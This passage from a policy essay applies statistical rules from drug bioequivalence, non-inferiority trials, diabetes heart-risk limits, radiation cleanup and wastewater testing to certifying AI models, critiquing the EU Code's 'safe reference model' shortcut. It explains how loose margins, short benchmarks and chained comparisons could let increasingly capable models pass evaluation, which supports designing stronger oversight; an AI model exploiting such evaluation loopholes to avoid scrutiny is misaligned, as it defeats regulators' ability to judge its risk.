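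Similar blood levels matter only if patients also do equally well, and the evidence on this is less consistent. Davit and colleagues cite a study of 182 patients who switched from a branded version of the blood thinner warfarin to a generic and showed no significant change in clotting or bleeding. A study that small can't rule out a modest increase in rare events. In another study, of 975 Israeli patients who switched to a different generic warfarin, some needed higher doses afterwards. Larger comparisons were more reassuring. Among 49,673 users of the heart drug metoprolol, for example, researchers found no difference in serious cardiovascular events between those taking the brand and those taking generics.

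Standard test conditions can also miss a difference that appears in use. One company found that its generic cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, was not equivalent to the original when volunteers took each in apple juice. The FDA responded with a new bioequivalence regulation.

### Limits that depend on the drug

Canadian regulators objected in 1973 that no single range suits every drug, and that objection has persisted. Regulators have responded by keeping 80–125% as a default and changing the limits for two groups of drugs.

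For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, a small change in blood level can make treatment fail or poison the patient. The European Medicines Agency narrows the limits for these drugs to 90–111%, where the upper limit is again the reciprocal of the lower (1/0.9 is about 1.11). With 24 volunteers and 20% variation, the observed ratio would have to be between about 99.3% and 100.7% to pass, so a company would need a far larger study unless the variation were smaller.

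For highly variable drugs, those with within-subject variation of 30% or more, regulators allow wider limits. European regulators permit this only for Cmax, and they calculate the limits as:

exp(±0.760 × *s*)

Here *s* is the within-subject standard deviation of the original product on the log scale. The formula gives 80–125% when variation is 30%, and the limits widen until variation reaches 50%.

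| Type of drug | European limits for the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Most drugs | 80–125% |
| Narrow therapeutic index | 90–111% |
| Highly variable, 45% variation (Cmax only) | 72–139% |
| Highly variable, 50% variation or more (Cmax only) | 70–143% |

The noisy generic in the last section's example failed, with 45% variation and an interval of 85–130%. If those figures had been for Cmax, the interval would have fitted within the wider limits.

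The limits depend on the variability of the original drug, not on the width of the study's confidence interval. This is the defence against the concern that they reward noise, which Schuirmann thought should never help a product to pass. To measure the drug's variability, companies have to give volunteers the original more than once. These drugs have proved safe and effective even though patients already experience large swings from dose to dose. For this reason, Davit and colleagues report, the drugs are generally believed to have a wide margin of safety.

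The defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a patient whose blood levels swing widely around the right average is in a different position from one whose average is permanently 35% too high. Regulators therefore also restrict the observed average ratio, however variable the drug is. Careless blood sampling could still inflate the measured variability and so widen the limits, which is one reason to cap them.

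International agreement is further along on the default 80–125% interval than on the exceptions. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted its M13A guideline in July 2024. It keeps 80–125% for most tablets and capsules that release their drug immediately. The next guideline in the series, *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (ICH, 2026), adopted in August 2026, covers when a company that has tested one strength of a product can skip human studies of the others. ICH has left narrow-index and highly variable drugs to a third guideline, M13C. In FDA slides from September 2025, *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline*, Zhang, Tampal and Raines (2025) estimated that a draft of M13C would be ready for consultation in June 2027.

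### Can a conventional number make a good rule?

Nothing changes in a patient's body at exactly 125%, and experts could have defended 120% or 130% about as well. That is a fair criticism of the number, but a weaker argument against having a fixed limit, because companies need to know the limit before they design a product and regulators need to apply the same limit to competitors. A fixed number meets both needs if it is roughly right and regulators can change it when evidence shows it is wrong for a particular drug.

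Carpenter and Tobbell argue that the FDA's bioequivalence rules of the late 1970s also helped make possible the Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, which opened the US market to generics. Once the concepts were settled, brand and generic manufacturers could bargain over patents and approvals without reopening the scientific dispute. The task force later advised against writing the decision criteria into a formal regulation, because bioequivalence was "often a matter of judgment" and the FDA could revise a guideline faster.

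The exact number has also mattered less than might be expected from the dispute over it. One of the task force's consultants wanted every generic's mean AUC to be within 10% of the original's, but the task force estimated that only about 1% of generics approved under existing procedures would fail that additional test.

But the typical generic was already close to the brand-name drug before the 1992 rule, so the rule can't be the only reason generics match so well. In an FDA review of 224 studies behind generics approved in 1984–86, the average AUC difference was about 3.5%. Davit and colleagues found about the same for 1996–2007. The rule's stricter statistical test may have kept out some bad products, which an average wouldn't reveal.

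A more likely explanation is that generic manufacturers aim for 100%. They have the original product to copy, and they gain nothing by delivering 20% more of the drug than the original does. Companies therefore rarely test the limits by trying to get as close to them as possible.

The rule also depends on the FDA's assumption that two products will have the same effect if they put the same ingredient into the blood at the same rate and to the same extent. The FDA assumes this because the original's clinical trials have already shown what those blood levels do. Over decades of prescribing, regulators have been able to find and correct exceptions. For example, after doctors raised concerns about the thyroid drug levothyroxine, the FDA tightened the permitted range of potency for every manufacturer's tablets, including brand-name ones.

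A cap on an AI system's time horizon would create a different incentive. A longer horizon makes a system more useful, so a developer would want to build one as close to the cap as the law allowed. Many systems would then be near the cap, where the cap's exact value and the false-pass rate matter most. The good record of the 80–125% interval comes mostly from products near its middle, so it offers little evidence about how a limit set by convention would perform when many systems are close to it.

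## Can a new AI model be certified by comparison with one already accepted?

The bioequivalence rules protect patients from generics that are too strong or too weak. Often, though, only one direction matters. Doctors don't object if a new drug works better than the old one, and a regulator that had accepted one AI model wouldn't object if the next were less capable of harm. Drug companies make one-sided comparisons with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new product is worse than a reference by more than a set margin.

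With a comparison, a regulator might not need to choose an absolute limit. If it already tolerates one model, a developer could try to show that a new one is no more dangerous. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers already has a shortcut based on this idea.

### What the trial has to rule out

Companies run non-inferiority trials mostly for an ethical reason. If an existing drug prevents strokes, researchers can't give half the patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one, called the control. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the method. Write C for the control's benefit, T for the new drug's benefit and M for the margin:

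H₀: C − T ≥ M

H₁: C − T < M

The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the control by at least the margin, M. The company rejects it if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M, so a drug that is worse by M or more has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The test sets no lower limit on C − T, so a drug that beats the control can pass too.

The term "non-inferior" is slightly misleading. If the margin is 2 points and the interval for C − T runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the new drug passes even though the data show that it is worse. The FDA cautions that a successful trial will only rarely justify calling two drugs equivalent or similar.

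The FDA sets the margin in two steps. The first is to estimate M1, the control's whole effect compared with placebo, from earlier trials. A new drug that falls short of the control by M1 is no better than placebo, so the margin can never exceed M1. The second is to choose M2, the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect, which is usually smaller than M1.

The FDA used this arithmetic when it reviewed the heart-attack drug reteplase. The control, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points in pooled placebo-controlled trials, with a 95% lower bound of 2.1. The FDA took the cautious figure, 2.1, as M1. It wanted a new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2, the largest acceptable increase in the death rate, was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

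Choosing M2 takes judgement. Drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined it "vaguely" and "subjectively", according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, and the final version offered no new definition. It is hard to see what definition would have satisfied them, because statistics can't settle how much protection against death a patient should give up for a more convenient drug.

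M1 has a different weakness. Without a placebo group, researchers can't measure the control's effect in the new trial, so they have to assume that it works as well as it did in the old ones. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption. If the control has stopped working, a new drug could match it and still be useless. For example, ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure when patients took them with diuretics and, often, digoxin. Doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, and the FDA doesn't know whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect on top of those.

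### A margin as large as the whole benefit

People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, often take warfarin to prevent strokes, but doctors have to use blood tests to adjust each patient's dose. A newer drug, ximelagatran, came in a fixed dose and needed no such monitoring. Kaul, Diamond and Weintraub (2005) reviewed its two large trials in *Trials and Tribulations of Non-Inferiority* and credited it with several advantages over warfarin, so a patient might reasonably have accepted slightly less protection against stroke in exchange.

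The second trial, SPORTIF V, enrolled 3,922 patients at 409 North American sites and followed them for a total of 6,405 patient-years. *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* gives the trial's margin as 2.0 percentage points a year, so ximelagatran would count as non-inferior if the trial ruled out two or more extra strokes or clots per 100 patients each year than with warfarin.

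The FDA's guidance reports a relative risk of 1.39, or 39% more strokes and clots on ximelagatran than on warfarin, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.12. If the two groups had equal follow-up, those figures imply about 37 events on warfarin and 51 on ximelagatran, or 1.2% and 1.6% a year. The difference is about 0.4 percentage points, and its interval, roughly −0.1 to 1.0, is well inside the margin.

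The 2-point margin was a problem in SPORTIF V because warfarin patients had so few events. In the six placebo-controlled trials from 1989 to 1993 that the FDA used as evidence for warfarin, the pooled event rates were about 6.5% a year on placebo and 2.4% on warfarin. Warfarin's benefit was about 4 points, so a margin of 2 would have preserved half of it. In SPORTIF V, the warfarin rate was only half as high. If warfarin still cut the risk by 64%, as in the FDA's pooled estimate, the placebo rate would have been about 3.2% a year and warfarin's whole benefit about 2 points. The margin would then have been as large as the benefit, and a drug no better than placebo would have been right at the limit.

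The FDA avoided this problem by using ratios, which tend to be more stable than absolute differences when event rates change. One of the old trials enrolled only patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. Their event rate on placebo was 13.3% a year, compared with 3–8% in the other trials, but warfarin reduced their risk by about the same proportion as in most of those trials.

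The pooled trials put the risk on warfarin at 0.361 times the risk on placebo, with an upper bound of 0.527. Turned upside down, that cautious bound gives an M1 of 1/0.527, or 1.90. Half of the effect on the log scale gives an M2 of √1.90, or 1.38. The same trial therefore supports very different headlines:

| Question | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the drugs differ significantly? | Ratio of 0.91 to 2.12, which includes 1 | No |
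| Is ximelagatran worse by less than 2.0 points a year? | Difference of about −0.1 to 1.0 points | Yes |
| Does it keep half of warfarin's effect? | Upper end of 2.12, against an M2 of 1.38 | Not shown |
| Does it work better than placebo? | Upper end of 2.12, against an M1 of 1.90 | Not shown |

The FDA's method is deliberately cautious because it takes the pessimistic end of two confidence intervals, one for warfarin's past effect and one for the new trial. The guidance also describes a less conservative method, which combines both uncertainties into a single standard error. Under that method, the test statistic for keeping half of warfarin's effect is −0.79, and a pass requires −1.96 or lower, so ximelagatran still fails. Testing whether it keeps any of warfarin's effect gives about −2.6, which would be enough to show that it beats placebo. The choice of method therefore determines whether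 the trial showed that ximelagatran works at all, but neither method shows that it keeps half of warfarin's benefit.

An AI regulator would meet the same problem if it set a margin in hours. One extra hour doubles a one-hour time horizon and barely changes a 20-hour one, so a ratio makes more sense. The regulator would also have to reverse the direction of the test, because the danger is a model that does too well. With a margin of 25%, the hypotheses would be:

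H₀: new model's horizon ≥ 1.25 × reference model's horizon

H₁: new model's horizon < 1.25 × reference model's horizon

Drug regulators are less familiar with using non-inferiority testing to compare risks. The FDA's guidance covers effectiveness and contains no recommendations about safety, but a draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency includes "non-inferiority of risk profiles" in its scope.

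### The EU's "safe reference models"

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. That chapter covers the most advanced models. Before releasing one, a developer must assess several kinds of large-scale risk, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

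A developer can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- On every relevant quick benchmark, it scores no higher than the reference, give or take "a negligible margin of error".
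- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk before release, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of its report to the AI Office, which oversees the Code. The developer still has to submit an initial report explaining why the model meets the conditions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, would also let them run lighter evaluations of such models.

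The benchmark condition resembles a non-inferiority test, but it lacks the numbers that would make it one:

| | FDA non-inferiority trial | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | A number fixed before the trial | A "negligible margin of error", plus "minor increases" that don't materially raise the risk |
| False-pass rate | Usually 2.5% | None stated |
| Sample size | Large enough to rule out the margin | None stated |
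| Evidence about the reference | Past trials, preferably against placebo | A full risk assessment, or release before 10 July 2025 |

With no tolerance, the benchmark condition would be far too strict. A model identical to the reference would score higher by chance on about half of all benchmarks, so with ten independent benchmarks it would score no higher on any of them only about once in a thousand attempts. The tolerance therefore decides most cases, and the only guidance developers have on its size is the word "negligible".

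Suppose that a developer takes it to mean "no statistically significant increase". The reference model can answer 50% of the questions in some dangerous field, and the new model can answer 60%. The table compares the developer's rule with a non-inferiority test that has a five-point margin and a 5% false-pass rate:

| Rule | New model | Chance of passing with 100 questions | With 1,000 questions |
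|---|---|---|---|
| No significant increase | 10 points more capable | 70% | Under 1% |
| No significant increase | Identical to the reference | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Non-inferiority | 10 points more capable | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Non-inferiority | Identical to the reference | 17% | 72% |

As in the octreotide trial, too little data makes a real difference easy to miss, so the first rule favours short benchmarks and the second favours long ones. A developer whose model really is similar would need about 1,700 questions for a 90% chance of passing the non-inferiority test. These figures treat the two models' answers as independent. In practice both models would answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones, so fewer questions would probably be enough.

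The Code tells developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". A careful developer could do this by running a proper non-inferiority test, and the AI Office could insist on one, but the Code doesn't require it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, and a review could add specific numbers.

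The rules for choosing a reference are even looser. A developer can use any model that was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, without a full assessment under the Code, as long as the developer knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This is understandable as a transitional rule, but a release date is weak evidence that a model is safe, just as doctors prescribing warfarin is weak evidence that it works.

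The constancy assumption applies here too. A reference model may have been acceptable because of the tools users had at the time, or because its developer watched closely for misuse. Better tools could make the same model more dangerous a year later. If a reference loses its status, the newer model's developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped, and the newer model can keep its exemptions in the meantime.

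The Code is more demanding than a statistical test in one respect. A developer that knows its new model is much better at planning cyberattacks can't use the shortcut just because the model did no better on a few light benchmarks. But this safeguard depends on what the developer knows, and the shortcut removes the outside evaluators who might have found what the developer missed.

### Formal tests for machine-learning models

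The statistical tools for a stricter rule already exist. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, describe a non-inferiority test for replacing one classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, with another. Both models run on the same data, and the null hypothesis is that the candidate performs worse by at least a preset margin. The uncertainty in the comparison comes from:

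variance of the difference = candidate's variance + reference's variance − 2 × covariance

Two models usually struggle with the same cases, which makes the covariance positive and the comparison more precise, much as in a crossover study.

The method also handles clustered data, such as several scans from one patient. In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that methods that treat clustered observations as independent underestimate uncertainty. In a non-inferiority test, that mistake lets too many bad models pass.

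Evaluators of AI agents could easily make the mistake of treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent. Kwa and colleagues had each system try about 170 tasks roughly eight times, or about 1,360 attempts. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, those attempts would contain only as much information as about 300 independent ones (1,360 divided by 1 + 7 × 0.5). An evaluator who treated all 1,360 as independent would report a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

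Checking a model is harder after release, because users often have no correct answers to check it against. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) estimate accuracy from signs such as the classifier's confidence in each answer. They first use data with known answers to learn how well those signs predict a correct answer. They then estimate the classifier's accuracy on the user's data and on the original test data, and compare the two estimates with a non-inferiority test. The only possible verdicts are "suitable" and "inconclusive".

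Across about 29,000 experiments, the filter did well on realistic changes of place and time. On a set of satellite images, it detected every drop in accuracy of more than three percentage points. But it assumes that the signs mean the same thing in the new data as in the old, and Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this without assuming something about how the data have changed. They suggest regular checks and an adjustment to the margin.

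Both methods guard against a classifier getting worse at its job. Reversing the sign would easily turn them into tests of whether a model has become too capable, but finding a score worth testing is harder. METR's template warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to a model's capacity for real-world harm, so even a flawless non-inferiority result on a poor benchmark would provide little evidence about how dangerous the model is.

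### How small steps add up

Suppose a regulator accepts a model with a four-hour time horizon and allows each new model to exceed the previous one by up to 25%. The second model can reach 5 hours, the third 6.25, and the sixth 12.2. The sixth model's horizon is then about three times the first's (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05), though every developer has followed the rule.

Medical researchers call this problem biocreep, and the trade site MedDeviceGuide lists it among the risks of comparing successive generations of medical devices. Streptokinase saved 2.6 lives per 100 patients. If each of three successors were worse than the drug before it by the reteplase margin of 1.05 percentage points, the third would leave patients slightly worse off than no treatment.

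Generic drugs don't drift like this because each manufacturer compares its product with the original. Two generics could in theory differ by 56%, if one were at 80% of the original and the other at 125%, but the same limits apply to the fiftieth generic as to the first. Unlike generic manufacturers, AI developers would have a commercial reason to use the whole 25% every time, so worst-case drift is likely.

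It is unclear whether the Code lets a model that qualified by comparison serve as the reference for another model. A reference model released since the Code's publication must have completed the full risk assessment. A model that qualified by comparison has skipped parts of that assessment, and the European Commission's text treats those parts as still to be done if the reference loses its status. The better reading therefore seems to be that such a model can't serve as a reference. But the Code doesn't explicitly forbid it, and a developer could argue that its model completed the assessment in the form the Code prescribes for similar models. METR's template repeats the conditions without settling the question.

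If chains are allowed, the benchmark condition permits only minor increases at each step, but no provision limits the total increase.

Developers can also legitimately change the reference model by putting each flagship model through a full assessment. Drift is then limited by the risk tiers the developer uses to judge the model, but developers write these tiers themselves and can revise them. A tier with a fixed number would limit drift more firmly. One example in METR's template begins when a model has a 50% chance of completing machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. A series of models would eventually reach that tier even if each improved only slightly on the last.

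A regulator could also stop drift by naming one reference model and comparing every later model with it. If the reference model's result were four hours and the margin were 25%, the ceiling would be five hours for all of them. The developer would have to keep the reference model and run it alongside each new one, which is much easier than recruiting patients for another warfarin trial.

Evaluators would also have to run the reference model with its original tools and the new model with the best available. Otherwise, if better tools raised the reference model's horizon from four hours to six, the ceiling would rise to seven and a half hours and the drift would return.

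At that point the comparison is close to an absolute limit of five hours. It still has the practical advantage that some measurement errors cancel. If the human times for every task were 30% too long, both models' horizons would be too long by the same factor and their ratio wouldn't change. But an error about the reference model's safety doesn't cancel. If the four-hour model was too dangerous to release, a new model that matches it is too.

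## Where do regulators already require proof that a harm is below a limit?

A regulator doesn't need a reference model if it writes the limit into the rule as a fixed number, such as eight hours for the time horizon. Developers then have to pass only the half of TOST that rules out values above the limit.

Dropping the "too low" half makes the test much easier to pass. In the earlier example of a highly variable drug, two identical products had about a one-in-eight chance of passing TOST with 24 volunteers. They would have a slightly better than even chance of passing the upper test alone. Brown and colleagues' main objection also no longer applies, because a product far enough below the limit can pass however noisy the data are.

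US regulators have used this one-sided form, or something close to it, for drug side effects, radioactive land and wastewater.

### Heart risk in diabetes drugs

The FDA approves drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lower blood sugar, which a company can usually show in three to six months. Finding out whether a drug also causes heart attacks takes much longer. The question became urgent when a published analysis suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely prescribed diabetes drug, raised the risk of heart attack. In *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, Krentz and Hompesch describe the experience with rosiglitazone as the main reason for the policy the FDA adopted in December 2008.

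Under the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company compared the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in patients taking its drug with the rate in a control group. A ratio of 1 meant no extra risk. What happened next depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that ratio:

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needs more data, if necessary from a large safety trial, before it applies for approval |
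| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug, but the company must generally run a trial afterwards to rule out 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA may approve the drug, generally without a further heart trial |

A drug that truly raised the risk by 80% had at most a 2.5% chance of passing the first stage. The FDA also wanted an independent committee to decide which events counted, without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

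The cost of such proof depends mainly on the number of events, because patients who stay healthy add little information about the ratio. If the two groups are the same size and *E* is the total number of events, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about 2/√*E*. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing, the limit must be 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors away from a ratio of 1 on the log scale. The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% false-pass rate and the 1.28 from the 90% power. Solving for *E* gives:

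*E* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln limit)²

That comes to about 122 events to rule out 1.8 and about 611 to rule out 1.3. If 2% of patients had an event each year, 611 events would take about 30,000 patient-years, such as 10,000 patients followed for three years. If 5% did, it would take about 12,000 patient-years. This is why the FDA asked companies to enrol older and sicker patients, who were also likely to take the drug once it was on sale.

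The two stages let a company sell its drug while it collected most of the evidence, so patients took the drug before anyone had ruled out a moderate increase in risk. With 122 events, a drug could pass the first stage with an observed risk increase of up to about 26%.

All these figures assume that the drug is harmless. If it raises the risk slightly, but by less than the limit, its maker needs far more events for the same 90% chance of passing:

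| True risk ratio | Events needed to rule out 1.8 | Events needed to rule out 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 122 | 611 |
| 1.1 | 174 | about 1,500 |
| 1.2 | 256 | about 6,600 |

A drug with a true ratio of 1.2 complies with a limit of 1.3, but few companies could afford to prove it. AI developers who built systems just under a legal cap would have the same difficulty.

The FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. The lower end of the confidence interval would then be at least 1.25, so the data that ruled out an 80% increase in risk would also be strong evidence of an increase of at least 25%. A regulator that looked only at the upper bound would approve the drug despite this evidence of harm.

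### What the heart trials found

By October 2018, companies had completed cardiovascular outcome trials for eight diabetes drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018), a trade-press preview of a meeting of FDA advisers. At that meeting, the FDA asked the advisers to discuss how useful it had been to rule out a risk ratio of 1.8 before approval and 1.3 overall.

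The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft replacement for the 2008 guidance, reported that no trial had found an increased risk of ischemic events (those caused by restricted blood flow). Some trials found a lower risk. Such results led the FDA to approve Jardiance and Victoza for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death, according to *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for New Type 2 Diabetes*, a report from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

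The FDA therefore stopped asking every company to rule out a fixed increase in heart risk. Its advisers had favoured requiring post-approval trials only when a drug's earlier data raised concerns. They also wanted data on heart problems other than those caused by clogged arteries.

The replacement sets minimum numbers of patients instead. A company should have at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with its drug, including 1,500 patients who took it for at least a year and 500 who took it for at least two. At least 600 should have established cardiovascular disease. If the control group had as many patient-years and 2% of patients had an event each year, the programme would produce about 160 events. If the drug were harmless, the programme would then have about a 96% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of 1.8 but only a 38% chance of ruling out 1.3. The FDA thus kept roughly the amount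 of data needed for its first stage but no longer routinely required the precision of the second.

The trials were useful even though none found harm, because each trial that ruled out a 30% increase gave doctors evidence about that drug that they had not had before. The results are weaker evidence about untested drugs. Even if the eight drugs were a random sample, finding all eight harmless would be consistent with up to 31% of such drugs being harmful. And they were probably not a random sample, because a company that saw worrying early results had a good reason to abandon the drug before an expensive trial.

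### When is a radioactive site clean?

The owner of a former nuclear site has to show that the remaining radioactivity is low enough for people to use the land or buildings again. Four US agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explain how to do this in the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), whose latest version came out in July. Its methods are recommendations, and separate regulations set the limits.

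Surveyors divide a site into survey units, take measurements in each, and pass or fail each unit as a whole. The EPA's *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026) describes two ways to set up the test, where X is the concentration of leftover radioactive material:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | X is above the limit | X is at or below the limit |
| Result of an inconclusive survey | The unit fails | The unit passes |
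| Who loses from a poor survey | The owner, whose clean land may fail | The public, who may get contaminated land |
| Extra check afterwards | None required | A calculation of the survey's actual power |

The EPA recommends choosing the null hypothesis by asking which mistake would do more damage. It would rather fail a clean unit than release a contaminated one, so it generally favours Scenario A, which it describes as "guilty until proven innocent", in contrast to a criminal trial.

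Scenario B is appropriate when the rule permits no added radioactivity. No survey can prove that a concentration is below zero, so under Scenario A every site would fail, including one that had never held any radioactive material. Under Scenario B, the planners choose a level above zero, called the discrimination limit, that the survey should be able to detect. The EPA Science Advisory Board (2025), a panel of outside experts, supported including Scenario B in the manual.

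Scenario B, with its power check, is close to the power approach that Schuirmann criticised in drug testing. It has the same fault, because the chance of wrongly releasing a unit varies with the precision of the data. An agency could avoid this by using Scenario A with the discrimination limit as the legal limit. It would then have to admit that the rule allows some added radioactivity, which may be why agencies under a "no added radioactivity" rule don't do this.

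Under Scenario A, an owner can improve the odds of showing that the land is below the limit in several ways. The number of measurements needed depends on the gap between the limit and the expected concentration, divided by the standard deviation of the measurements. If the limit is 100 units, the expected concentration is about 70, and the standard deviation is 30, this ratio is about 1. The EPA advises owners to aim for a higher ratio, because the number of measurements rises steeply below 1, but notes that going beyond about 3 brings little further benefit. The owner could reach 2 by cleaning the land to 40 units or by using a method that halves the standard deviation. An AI developer could likewise build a system whose expected harm is further below the limit.

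The right false-pass rate also depends on how quickly harm increases above the limit. Radiation regulators assume that risk is proportional to dose, so a dose of 16.5 where the limit is 15 means 10% more risk. The EPA therefore accepts a fairly high false-pass rate right at the limit if the rate falls for sites further above it. If harm began suddenly at some threshold, regulators would need a lower rate.

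It isn't clear which assumption is closer to the truth for AI systems. A system with a nine-hour horizon may be only slightly more dangerous than one with an eight-hour horizon. But if some harmful project becomes feasible at about nine hours, the extra hour could matter a great deal.

### Reversing the presumption for wastewater

US factories and sewage works need permits to discharge wastewater into rivers. To check that the wastewater isn't poisonous, a laboratory keeps small animals, such as water fleas or minnows, in a sample diluted to the concentration expected in the river. It keeps others in clean water, called the control, and compares how well the two groups survive, grow or reproduce.

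The traditional test presumes that the wastewater is harmless and looks for a statistically significant difference from the control. The EPA capped the risk of failing harmless wastewater at 5% but set no cap on the risk of passing toxic wastewater. In 2010 it offered permitting authorities an alternative, the Test of Significant Toxicity (TST), which it modelled on bioequivalence testing. The EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) reverses the hypotheses:

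H₀: average result in wastewater ≤ *b* × average result in control

H₁: average result in wastewater > *b* × average result in control

For long-term harm, including slower growth and reproduction, *b* is 0.75, so the discharger has to show that the wastewater reduces the result by less than 25%. Short-term survival tests use a stricter *b* of 0.80 because they measure deaths.

The effect on pass rates depends heavily on the laboratory. Imagine a test with ten water fleas in wastewater and ten in clean water, where those in clean water average 20 young each. In a precise laboratory the standard deviation is 2 young, and in a noisy one it is 8. With the 20% false-pass rate that the EPA recommends for water fleas, the approximate chances of passing are:

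| True effect of the wastewater | Precise laboratory, traditional test | Precise laboratory, TST | Noisy laboratory, traditional test | Noisy laboratory, TST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | Almost 100% | 95% | 76% |
| 10% fewer young | 31% | Almost 100% | 87% | 54% |
| 30% fewer young | Almost 0% | 2% | 51% | 12% |

Under the traditional test, a discharger with slightly harmful wastewater is far more likely to pass with the noisy laboratory, and one with clearly harmful wastewater still passes there about half the time. The TST instead gives dischargers a reason to use a precise laboratory. With a precise laboratory, it also passes more mildly affected wastewater than the traditional test does, so a presumption of toxicity isn't stricter for everyone.

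Moore and Moore (2013) raised the dischargers' complaint that the TST treats all wastewater as toxic until there is strong statistical evidence otherwise, which causes more false failures when the test animals vary a lot. In the noisy laboratory, harmless wastewater fails nearly a quarter of the time (last column), compared with 5% under the traditional test, so a discharger could face a permit violation because of variation among the water fleas used in the test.

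The objection is fair, but the discharger can reduce the false failures to about 8% by testing 20 animals in each group instead of ten. It has to decide on the larger test in advance, because it can't add animals once the test is over.

The EPA had also made a large concession to dischargers by choosing unusually high false-pass rates, ranging from 5% for sea-urchin fertilization tests to 25% for fathead minnow growth tests. It chose them after analysing more than 2,000 real tests and running over a million simulations. It wanted to catch unacceptable toxicity at least 75% of the time while failing wastewater with an effect of 10% or less no more than 5% of the time. With a 5% false-pass rate for water fleas, harmless wastewater would fail more than half the time in the noisy laboratory.

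A rule that puts the burden of proof on the company can still lose much of its protective effect if it allows a high false-pass rate. A 25% rate may be tolerable for a discharge that a laboratory will test again in a few months, but it would be much harder to defend for an AI system that a developer can't recall once its weights are public.

The EPA has never required the TST. It still considers the traditional test valid and, in a training module, describes the TST as "another option" (EPA, 2024).

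### Is safety harder to prove than danger?

The statistician Irwin Bross argued in 1985 that proving safety is much harder than proving a hazard. If he was right, a rule that presumes a harm is above the limit until a company proves otherwise would place an unreasonable burden on companies.

The diabetes calculation shows that this isn't true of the statistics alone. Proving that a harmless drug has a risk ratio below 1.3 takes about 611 events. Proving that a drug with a true ratio of 1.3 is harmful, by ruling out a ratio of 1, takes the same number, because the error rates and the distance between the true ratio and the one being ruled out are the same.

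In practice, though, Bross had a point, because the distance between a drug's true risk ratio and the ratio to be ruled out is often different in the two cases. A very dangerous drug can be detected quickly. If it tripled the risk, about 35 events would be enough. A safe drug's ratio is usually close to 1, so the distance depends on the limit the regulator sets. A tighter limit requires more events to prove safety, and if the limit is no added risk at all, a drug that neither raises nor lowers risk cannot be proven to meet it.

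The philosopher Deborah Mayo's *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (1985) asks what an FDA committee could have meant by "no proof of unsafety". The phrase could describe a drug that had passed a demanding test or one that had never faced such a test. The EPA, by contrast, wrote of the TST that a discharger "can in fact prove a negative". This is possible because the discharger has to show only that the effect is smaller than 25%, not that there is no effect.

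A more radical reply is that regulators shouldn't frame the question as a test at all. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* argues that risk assessment mainly means estimating the size of a risk, and that regulation can no longer work by sorting things into safe and unsafe. The FDA's warning about an estimated ratio of 1.5 supports part of this, since reporting only a pass would have hidden the most important finding. But a regulator still has to decide whether a product may go on sale, and without a rule for handling the estimate's uncertainty, that decision is left to whoever reads the estimate.

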